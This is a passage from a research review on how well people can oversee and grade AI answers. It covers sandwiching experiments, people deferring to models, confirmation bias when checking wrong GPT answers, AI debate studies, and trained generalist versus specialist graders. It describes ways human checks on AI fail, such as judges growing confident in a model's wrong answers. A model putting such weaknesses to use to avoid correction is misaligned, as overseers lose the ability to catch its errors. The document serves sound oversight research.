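| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, four answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone did with the best prompting. The "experts" in the last row did not take part in the experiments. The MMLU figure is a guess about how a committee of specialists would perform, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had time to read the story.

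Only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model's score. The exclusions are reasonable, since sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but they removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real graders rarely do.

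The model's help made people more accurate, but on MMLU it made them too confident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The pooled answer reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation for the MMLU results: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

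A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any skill at evaluating the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 57. About 14 of the guesses will be right, for a total of 57. The model also gets 57% right, and it does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, they get 43 + 0.57 × 57 ≈ 75.5 right.

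These starting figures match the MMLU results for people alone and the model alone, and the total of 75.5 is almost exactly the 75.4% that people achieved with the model. Participants could therefore have reached their score without judging any of the model's answers, just by recognizing which questions they could answer themselves, though the match doesn't prove that they did.

The gain shrinks as the model improves, because the model increasingly knows what the person knows:

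| Model alone | Person and model | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 75.5% | 18.5 points |
| 75% | 85.8% | 10.8 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points |
| 98% | 98.9% | 0.9 points |

With a good enough model, the strategy can make the result worse. If the person is wrong about two of the 43 answers they think they know, the total in the last row falls to 96.9%, below the 98% the model gets alone.

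Recchia and colleagues' evidence comes from the transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. But people ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if they were cross-examining the model skilfully. So the transcripts are consistent with simple deference but don't establish it.

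The number of messages made no difference on QuALITY. Deference explains these results less well, since the same calculation gives 72% and people achieved 77%. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the story, a check that requires no specialist knowledge.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on questions they were unlikely to know the answers to. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the full results. Study 1 recruited 192 people online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer with a probability. Each person got three questions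 that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in advance and one it had answered wrongly, but knew only that it was right most of the time.

Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time.

Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had answered incorrectly, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been right on about 82% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. They therefore corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that it had got right.

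Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see what had gone right. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to arguing for the correct answer. In 12 others, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, cheated or apparently clicked the wrong option. In the remaining 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its responses. Skilled questioning therefore caught at most 40 of the 192 wrong answers (21%). It would catch fewer from a model that didn't contradict itself.

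Half of the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each answer:

| | Final accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both arguments | 73% | 0.376 |
| Saw neither | 69% | 0.329 |

Seeing both arguments did not significantly change how much people's overall accuracy improved, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when weak AI models acted as judges.

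The people who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores. These scores seem to add the errors for both options, which doubles them. Otherwise, a group that was right 73% of the time could have scored 0.27 even by claiming complete certainty about every answer. The people who saw both arguments did no better than someone who always gave the model's answer a 75% chance, which would score 0.375 on the doubled scale.

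Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't seen the arguments trusted the model more, and it was usually right. This is probably only part of the explanation, because putting more than 75% confidence in the model's answers would eventually worsen their Brier score. Still, a procedure that makes people more sceptical can worsen that score when the model is usually right, even if it helps them catch more of the model's mistakes.

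### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in Study 1 spent a median of about seven minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. The 106 participants in Study 2 had more time and could use the internet. They were British freelancers who were paid $17.50 per question and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer by GPT-4, gave a second probability, did about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.

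Half of the participants also got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its own answer. The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't 74%, both slightly below GPT-4's 75%. When specialists reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers, they thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the truth.

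On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, so it added to the effect of reading a wrong answer instead of undoing it. Their confidence did rise less for wrong answers. By the end, the odds they gave GPT-4's answer had grown about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong.

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. One found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another researched each suggested point, found that it agreed with the AI, and took that as confirmation.

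A researcher who looks for a contradiction and finds none has reason to be a little more confident in an answer, so rising confidence in some wrong answers isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a careful researcher starts with 75% confidence in each answer, and a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Their confidence should rise to 83% if the search finds nothing and fall to 27% if it finds a contradiction. It will rise for 60% of the wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers will fall from 75% to about 60%, because the drops are much larger than the rises.

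In Study 2 the average rose. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. But the evidence itself may have been misleading. Recchia and colleagues chose the 12 questions because GPT-4 got them wrong, and GPT-4 had learned from much the same web pages that participants were reading. A page that misled the model could also mislead a fair-minded reader. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to see a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer before they research the same question.

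Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer, though not as part of the randomized experiment. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as people who had seen it, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, and two got only 50% and 58%. With only ten people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer brought everyone's accuracy closer to the model's. If so, pooling the verdicts of people who had seen it would also be less useful.

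Of all 116 participants, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and ten in law. In the main analysis, neither kind of experience significantly predicted how much probability people gave to correct answers. But the analysis pooled all 48 questions, so the questions on law and Lojban could have masked any advantage a doctor had on the surgery questions.

### Two opposed arguments

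Participants in Study 2 heard only one side of the case. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The judge may not know enough to find a flaw in an argument, but an opponent who knows as much as the speaker can point it out.

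Early experiments with this design had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of only one or two turns didn't make judges more accurate on QuALITY questions. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 had more encouraging results with debates about texts that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, non-specialist judges were right up to 88% of the time. Judges were less accurate when the single adviser was more capable, presumably because a more capable adviser was more convincing when arguing for the wrong answer.

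### Disputed claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions where people already had strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 Americans as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims such as "cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones". They gave a verdict and a confidence rating, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with an adviser.

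| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Before getting any help, the judges were so overconfident that they scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by reporting 50% confidence every time. A single adviser made them much more overconfident, while debate reduced their overconfidence. Even after a debate, they could have improved their score to 0.21 by reporting 70% confidence every time.

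Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both groups of judges. The single adviser lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63% to 56%, but raised that of sceptical judges from 59% to 64%. Mainstream judges ended up 15 points more accurate with debate than with the adviser. Sceptical judges ended up only about five points more accurate, and that gap could be due to chance.

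The comparison favours debate in one respect, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher, so selection may not explain much of the difference, but careful people might gain more from any kind of help.

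The adviser was also unusually unreliable, because the researchers assigned it a side at random. It argued for the correct answer in 218 sessions and the wrong one in 230. The session counts show that judges ended up agreeing with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If they had followed an adviser that was right 75% of the time at those same rates, their accuracy would have been:

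0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.37 = 0.72

This is slightly higher than the 70.1% they reached with debate. Judges would do equally well with either method if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. The estimate is rough, because a model may be more or less persuasive when it argues for its own answer than when it is assigned a side. But a company that uses a model normally gets the model's own answer, which is the situation Recchia and colleagues studied. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with a new oversight method than with a leading model that gave and defended its own answer.

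### Debates on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or hearing from a single adviser. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

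Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate (p = 0.028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser, a change that could easily be due to chance. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people read a debate in this part of the study and about 80 had an adviser.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the real improvement. The debate group started ten points lower than the adviser group, and a group that starts below 50% on two-option questions will tend to improve even if people just guess again. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance, because with 92 people the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The evidence is stronger when people who read a debate before a group discussion are included. Across both groups, 61.3% answered correctly after the debate, which is unlikely to be luck.

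Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. They were overconfident, but their ratings were still informative, and a company could use them to decide which verdicts to recheck. Confidence ratings from the urologists who tried to spot AI-written abstracts were much less useful.

Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% of people right before the discussion and 62.2% after, perhaps because their mistakes were no longer independent.

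### Procedure in place of knowledge

A good procedure seems to help non-specialists most when it turns a question they can't answer into one they can. A participant who didn't have time to read a QuALITY story could still look up a quotation. A participant who knew no contract law could notice that GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself. In a debate, one model can point out an omission the judge would have missed.

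In all these cases, the judge still needs a source for the knowledge they lack. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it provides that knowledge, as in the experiments with hidden texts. If neither debater knows that a drug's recommended dose has changed, the judge won't find out from their debate. If the judge can't check the facts in dispute, they may have to rely on which side sounds more convincing.

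On Carro and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better without a debate than people did with one, choosing the true statement 85% and 93% of the time, respectively. A company that only wanted correct verdicts on these statements would have done better to ask one of those models, though it would then need some way to check the model. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

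Specialists did not get the same help as non-specialists in any of these experiments. A lawyer might gain as much as a layperson from hearing both sides of a legal question, and the gap between them would then remain. The experiments also don't measure how much people can learn about judging. Everyone in Study 1 got the same tips on questioning the model, so there was no untrained comparison group. Training that teaches graders a procedure needs a separate test.

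### If the specialists disagree

Sandwiching has no clear measure of success when the specialists disagree. Suppose non-specialists use a new method to judge 100 medical answers, and two doctors judge the same answers. The doctors agree with each other on 78, and the non-specialists agree with one doctor on 80 and the other on 76. The non-specialists agree with the doctors about as often as the doctors agree with each other, so by that standard the method has succeeded.

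But these figures also mean that the non-specialists contradicted both doctors on 11 of the 78 answers the doctors agreed on. Those 11 judgments are probably mistakes, and the second doctor, by definition, made none of them. Researchers could score the method only on the 78 undisputed answers, where it gets 86%, but that would leave out the 22 hardest cases, where a company most needs a reliable method.

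When experts disagree about values, like the psychiatrists who wanted different things from a chatbot, someone has to choose a standard before the experiment begins. The non-specialists could then learn to apply it, but their agreement with it wouldn't show that it was the right standard.

Scoring by agreement with specialists also can't show that a method makes non-specialists better than the specialists. If people working with a strong model correctly reject an answer that the doctors wrongly accept, their judgment is scored as a mistake. This is a realistic possibility, since GPT-6 Astra has already corrected physicists' solutions to their own problems. Sandwiching is meant to find methods that still work beyond the specialists' knowledge, so researchers need at least some questions whose answers don't depend on a specialist's opinion, such as questions about planted errors or the results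 of completed experiments.

Mistakes by specialists could also distort the finding about confirmation bias. Specialists verified the 48 answers in Study 2, but if two were still wrong and GPT-4 had answered both questions correctly, the study would count those two among GPT-4's 12 wrong answers. In a sixth of the apparent cases of misplaced trust, people would then have researched the question and correctly become more confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the researchers wrote the true and false statements, and no specialist checked them. In both studies, a new group of specialists could check the questions on which people's answers differed most from the answer key, ideally without seeing the key.

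## Trained generalists and specialists compared

In most studies that gave different graders the same material, the graders differed in knowledge, training and working conditions at once, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

### Crowd workers and translators

The most informative comparison comes from machine translation, though the systems it covered are now outdated. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) regraded translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition between translation systems. The texts were news stories, translated from English to German or from Chinese to English. Each story had ten translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

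Crowd workers and professional translators both scored the translations on the same simple scale, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). A second group of professional translators used a detailed method they had been trained in. They highlighted up to five errors in each segment (usually a sentence), gave each error a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and judged whether it was major or minor. A perfect segment scored 0. Most major errors added five points and most minor ones added one, so a sentence with one major mistranslation and two minor errors would score 7.

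Comparing the crowd workers' scores with the translators' scores on the same scale shows the effect of the grader, and comparing the two groups of translators shows the effect of the method. Freitag and colleagues treated the error marking as the standard. Ten translations make 45 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each evaluation put in the same order as the standard. A random order would match about half.

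| Graders and method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Translators, simple scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 (one tie) |
| Crowd workers, simple scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| The competition's own graders | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

When translators did the grading, the grading method had almost no effect on the ranking. Using crowd workers instead changed the ranking modestly for German and greatly for Chinese, where the crowd workers' ranking was only slightly better than random. The translators scored both human translations from Chinese well above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh.

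For German, the crowd workers made their biggest mistake on a human translation that deliberately strayed from the original's wording. Linguists had produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could. The translators ranked it above every machine translation, but the crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

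The crowd workers also gave higher scores and distinguished less between translations. Their average scores for the ten German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the translators' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Noise can easily reorder scores as close together as the crowd workers'. Seven of the ten Chinese averages were within 0.08 points of each other.

The translators also got more practice at scoring than the crowd workers, so the difference between the groups may reflect method as well as knowledge. Six translators used the simple scale and scored about 7,000 German segments each, while the 276 crowd workers scored about 51 each. Each segment received three scores from translators and one from crowd workers. More scores would have reduced the noise in the crowd workers' averages, though probably not their preference for literal wording.

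The standard also favours translators, because translators set it. If they share a taste that ordinary readers don't, they will agree with each other and the crowd workers will look wrong. The error marking partly guards against this because translators had to point to a specific mistake before taking off points.

A poor grading procedure can evidently cancel the advantage of better-qualified graders. For German, the competition's own graders were a mix of researchers and translators, yet their ranking was much further from the standard than the crowd workers' ranking. They scored fewer than half of the segments, and they scored different documents for different systems, so a system could gain from being assigned easy documents.

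The method did matter for individual sentences. The two groups of translators agreed much less about these than about whole systems. Their rank correlation was about 0.5, which corresponds to putting roughly three in four pairs of sentences in the same order. A developer choosing between systems could have used the cheaper scale, but one looking for particular bad translations would have had reason to pay for error marking.

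Training in the error-marking method didn't make the translators equally strict. The harshest of the six who marked German took off 45% more points than the most lenient, and for Chinese the gap was 79%. These differences had little effect on the ranking because every translator graded all ten versions of the same documents, so a harsh translator was harsh to every system.

It is also hard to find people who will complete detailed error marking. For *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), researchers recruited 24 people to mark errors in corporate translations, and only two finished. Those two ranked the companies' official translations below language models' translations, so the clear lead that human translations had in 2020 no longer holds everywhere.

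Freitag and colleagues didn't have crowd workers mark errors, so their study can't show how much closer training and a detailed method would have brought non-specialists' judgments to those of the translators.

### Freelance writers checking summaries

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, tested prospective graders by planting errors in summaries of science fiction stories about 5,000 words long. They highlighted clauses and altered half of them, for example by swapping one character's name for another's. Graders had to decide whether the story supported each clause.

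Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15. All had the platform's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. If everybody guessed when they didn't know, the crowd workers knew the answer for 24% of the clauses and the freelancers for 80%.

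The gap can't have much to do with subject knowledge, although Krishna and colleagues present it as a reason to hire experts. A reader doesn't need an English degree to notice that the wrong character leaves the spaceship. The gap more likely arose because the freelancers read the story. Several of them later said that reading the whole document was essential, and Krishna and colleagues paid them by the hour for the time they actually took. Crowd workers normally earn a fixed amount per task, which rewards skimming.

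Selection may explain some of the gap too. Nine freelancers took the test, and Krishna and colleagues hired the six who scored at least 85%. If the 90% describes only those six, it was bound to be high. Testing people and keeping the best is a good way to find graders, but the result is better evidence for the value of the test than of a writing career.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys how researchers evaluate machine-written text. It leaves open whether crowd workers do badly because they lack expertise or because the studies treat them poorly. It cites a review of language research on Mechanical Turk in which 28% of studies had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions. Workers rated 35% of the people who posted the tasks as paying poorly or very badly.

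Breaking the task into smaller questions helped people who already worked carefully. When freelancers gave a story summary a single score for accuracy, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. When freelancers judged every clause separately and the researchers averaged the results, the average standard deviation was 6.8. For summaries of biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Different people used the two methods, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement.

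### Three short trainings

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, varied the training while drawing all their graders from the same pool of crowd workers. Each person read five texts and said whether a human or a machine had written them. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, and the machine was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of training:

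- Instructions told people to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned them that grammar, spelling and style could mislead.
- Examples gave people three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and an explanation.
- Comparison used the same practice texts, but paired each one with a text from the other source that began the same way.

| Training | Accuracy | Verdicts marked "definitely" |
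|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 53% |

Only the training with examples produced a statistically significant improvement, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. This training raised accuracy by five percentage points but raised the share of confident verdicts by about 15. A company that judged the training by how sure its graders felt afterwards would have greatly overestimated how much it helped.

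The training with examples shifted people's attention from form towards content, which was a better place to look, but they mostly couldn't interpret what they saw there. Clark and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their verdicts. Without training, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. After the training, 33% concerned form and 50% concerned content.

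This result is discouraging for brief training, but not for training in general. Three practice texts are very few. Milička and colleagues found that Czech speakers improved at a similar task when they learned the right answer after every one of 17 pairs. There may also have been little to teach, since a short text by GPT-3 may not contain any reliable clue to its origin. Trainers have much more to teach when the task is grading an answer against stated criteria.

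### Newer comparisons

Figures in *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) appear to strongly support using trained non-specialists as graders. The benchmark has 25 tasks that involve building a financial model, such as a spreadsheet that values a company. The tasks that professionals completed took them 18 hours on average. Annotators graded the AI systems' spreadsheets with detailed rubrics, and their scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's.

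However, the annotators had finance degrees and two to three years' experience with financial data, so they weren't generalists. They lacked experience building such models from scratch. A finance analyst also guided them and verified their scorecards, so the 0.965 correlation may partly reflect the analyst's corrections. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in how harshly people grade.

Most of the remaining disagreements between the annotators and the expert were about whether somebody else could check, maintain and rely on the spreadsheet, which people learn to judge by building financial models and inheriting other people's. Few were about whether the numbers were right. The annotators also agreed with each other slightly more (0.986) than with the expert, as we'd expect if they all understood the rubric well but lacked the same experience.

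In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) trained people who already had legal knowledge. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers attended a session on the EU's AI Act. They then read 120 machine-written excerpts from the technical documents of imaginary AI systems. Three of them rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with a particular article of the Act.

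Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, just below the level at which social scientists usually draw even tentative conclusions. Two of the six had strong biases in opposite directions, one averaging 0.917 points too low and the other 0.600 too high. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786. (Removing the people who disagree most will nearly always raise agreement, and Marino and colleagues sensibly kept them in.)

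The session mainly taught the law, covering the Act and its articles. Marino and colleagues don't describe any practice exercise in which the annotators scored the same excerpt and compared results. Such an exercise would have exposed a gap of one and a half points almost immediately, but it might not have settled every dispute. One excerpt about credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s, a split too wide to be explained only by differences in how harshly the annotators graded.

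For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people and clinically trained experts rated AI replies to people seeking emotional support. Sixty replies had ratings from two experts:

| Quality of the reply | Kappa between two experts | Kappa between average lay and average expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed with each other more than lay people agreed with them on the first two qualities, but not on the third. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so lay people's lower figures on the first two probably reflect a different standard, not just carelessness. The estimates are rough because there were only 60 replies, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

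*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that subject experts agreed less on hard cases. Subject experts, careful non-experts, crowd workers and language models all labelled the same texts, which weren't AI outputs. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models disagreed on. Agreement among the careful non-experts fell similarly.

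A company could use this pattern to decide where to spend specialists' time. If several cheap models agree on an output, a specialist would probably agree too. If the models disagree, one specialist's verdict is not enough. The method misses mistakes the models share, and it may not work for every kind of output. Nobody could reliably predict from the text alone which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on.

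### Putting the specialist's knowledge in the rubric

A grader doesn't need to know a fact if the rubric states it. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) studied what different people would put in a rubric. They interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and a group of lay people who had used a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three questions in their area, first from the question alone and then after reading three AI answers.

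One question, from someone trying to manage their blood sugar, was about breakfast cereal. A dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of fibre and protein. A lay user wrote "Suggest other cereal solutions." For a question about Crohn's disease, all the dietitians listed foods to avoid, while the lay users wanted the answer to recommend foods that wouldn't cause a flare-up. A grader who knows nothing about nutrition can apply the dietitians' criteria with a food label in hand, but would have to know the answer already to apply the lay users' criteria.

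The lay users asked for things that the specialists overlooked, such as short answers, clear headings and reasons for each recommendation. In mathematics they wanted diagrams, which no teacher mentioned. Specialists may forget how hard their subject is for others to follow. The study was small and nobody used the criteria to grade anything, so it doesn't show whose criteria would have produced better grades.

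Krumdick and colleagues' automated grader agreed more closely with human graders when it used a rubric written by specialists. The correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.63 with the rubric, but only 0.20 when it followed general instructions from someone without financial expertise. The rubric also took the grader through the work one category at a time, so some of the gain may come from better organization rather than the specialists' knowledge. Even with the rubric, the grader was too generous. Rubrics can also fail, as in JudgmentBench, where attorneys who used them did little better than chance.

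*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that non-specialists can't reliably judge AI answers on subjects such as health or geopolitics. It is a white paper from Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations with panels of experts. The study didn't test any non-specialists. Pairs of experts applied written standards to AI answers about the news, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.65 and 0.83.

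Of those tasks, agreement was highest on classifying a cited source as scholarly, journalistic, commercial or one of three other types. This is also the task that a trained generalist could most plausibly do. The white paper shows that experts can apply clear standards consistently, but not that the standards require experts. Forum AI's own selection process gives training and evaluation skill a large role. The company considers subject knowledge insufficient by itself, and has every candidate work through practice cases, some of which already have scores.

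### Frame-of-reference training

Psychologists have studied evaluation training longest in the workplace, where managers rate their staff. One manager's 4 out of 5 for communication may be another's 2. Since the early 1980s, researchers have tested a method called frame-of-reference training, which teaches everybody the same meaning for each score. A typical session has five steps:

1. The trainer explains each quality on the form and the scale for rating it.
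2. The trainer describes behaviour that deserves a high, middling or low score on that quality.
3. The trainees watch a recording of someone at work and rate it on their own.
4. They compare their ratings and explain them.
5. The trainer reveals the target scores, which experts have usually set, and explains where the trainees went wrong.

The group then repeats the last three steps with new recordings. If a trainee gives a friendly but vague manager a 5 for communication when the target score is 2, the trainer can point out that the manager never told the employee what to change, and that friendliness belongs under a different heading. The trainee then knows to listen for clear instructions in the next recording.

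In 1994, David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt combined the results of earlier experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved the accuracy of ratings by an average of 0.83 standard deviations, more than any other single type of training they examined. Sylvia Roch and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with more studies and found a smaller effect of 0.50 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the 1994 estimate, or 69% by the 2012 estimate.

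The later estimate is probably the better guide because it draws on more evidence. It is still twice the 0.25 standard deviations that Clark and colleagues found for training with examples, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and measures were different. In frame-of-reference training, people also learn a scale and discuss their mistakes, which Clark and colleagues' crowd workers didn't do.

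These experiments are limited evidence about grading AI for two reasons. First, they usually measured accuracy as closeness to the experts' target scores, so a trainee who repeated a mistake in those scores would have been counted as accurate. Second, the trainees mostly rated behaviour that any adult can understand, such as how a manager talks to an employee. We can't tell from the results whether a few hours of training would prepare the same people to judge a surgeon's technique.

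### Exam markers without teaching experience

Exam marking is closer to grading AI answers, since markers read written work and apply a list of criteria. Many countries require markers to have taught the subject. In 2009, Lucy Royal-Dawson and Jo-Anne Baird tested whether teaching experience was necessary to mark an English test for 14-year-olds in England. They recruited 57 markers from four backgrounds: experienced markers, teachers, trainee teachers, and English graduates who had never taught. All received the normal marker training and then marked the work of the same 97 students.

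Royal-Dawson and Baird compared each mark with a reference mark and concluded that markers didn't need teaching experience to be accurate. Their design is one of the best available for separating professional experience from training, because the markers all had the same training and marked the same work. Freitag and colleagues' study couldn't separate the two.

However, this comparison doesn't separate subject knowledge from training. The graduates had studied English for years and had presumably learned a lot about how to read an essay. A physics graduate with the same training might have done worse. The medical equivalent would be to compare practising doctors with medical school graduates who had never treated a patient, whom few companies would call generalists.

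The result may also depend on the type of question. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggested giving different types of question to markers with different backgrounds, which makes sense only if experience helps more with some questions than with others. Markers need little judgment to check whether a student named two characters, but much more to decide whether an unusual interpretation of a poem is original or confused.

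Still, the study gives reason to doubt that companies should pay for years of professional experience. The most experienced attorneys in JudgmentBench came no closer to the intended ranking than their juniors, and years of teaching made no significant difference to how the Greek teachers handled a wrong mark. A company may need graders who know the subject, but they could be recent graduates.

### Errors that training can and cannot correct

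Harshness and leniency are the easiest grading errors to correct with training, because a few practice cases with known scores reveal them. Training rarely removes them completely. Freitag and colleagues' translators, for example, still differed in how harshly they graded after being trained.

Training can also correct a misread criterion if the criterion has a definite meaning. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists in training labelled sentences that expressed an evaluation, such as praise or criticism. Agreement was low, and the researchers realized that the guidelines hadn't said whether to count evaluations that a sentence only implied. The annotators couldn't have learned the right reading through practice until someone decided which it was.

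*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting language models for particular countries, therefore recommends checking a draft guideline against a list of common ambiguities before any specialist sees it. Otherwise, specialists would spend expensive time in a practice session discovering that the instructions have two meanings. Even with a clear guideline and a practice session, some graders will still disagree because they want different things from an answer, as the three psychiatrists did.

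Brief training can't supply missing subject knowledge. A generalist can learn in an afternoon that an answer should lose eight points for recommending a dangerous dose, but not which doses are dangerous. If the rubric lists the safe dose of one drug and the answer recommends a different drug, the generalist has to guess or look up the safe dose.

An average score can hide this difference. Suppose a set of AI answers contains 30 errors. Twenty are visible to any careful reader, such as a contradiction or an unanswered part of the question, and ten require subject knowledge. An untrained specialist is distracted by style and catches 60% of each kind. Training raises the share to 90%, but a generalist never catches the errors that require subject knowledge:

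| Grader | Visible errors caught (of 20) | Subject errors caught (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained specialist | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Trained generalist | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Trained specialist | 18 | 9 | 27 |

If a study reported only the total errors caught, the untrained specialist and the trained generalist would look equally good. But the generalist missed all ten subject errors, which may well be the most dangerous ones. Nine more trained generalists would catch the remaining visible errors but none of the subject errors. Together, the generalist and the untrained specialist would catch about 25 errors if their mistakes are independent, because each catches errors the other misses.

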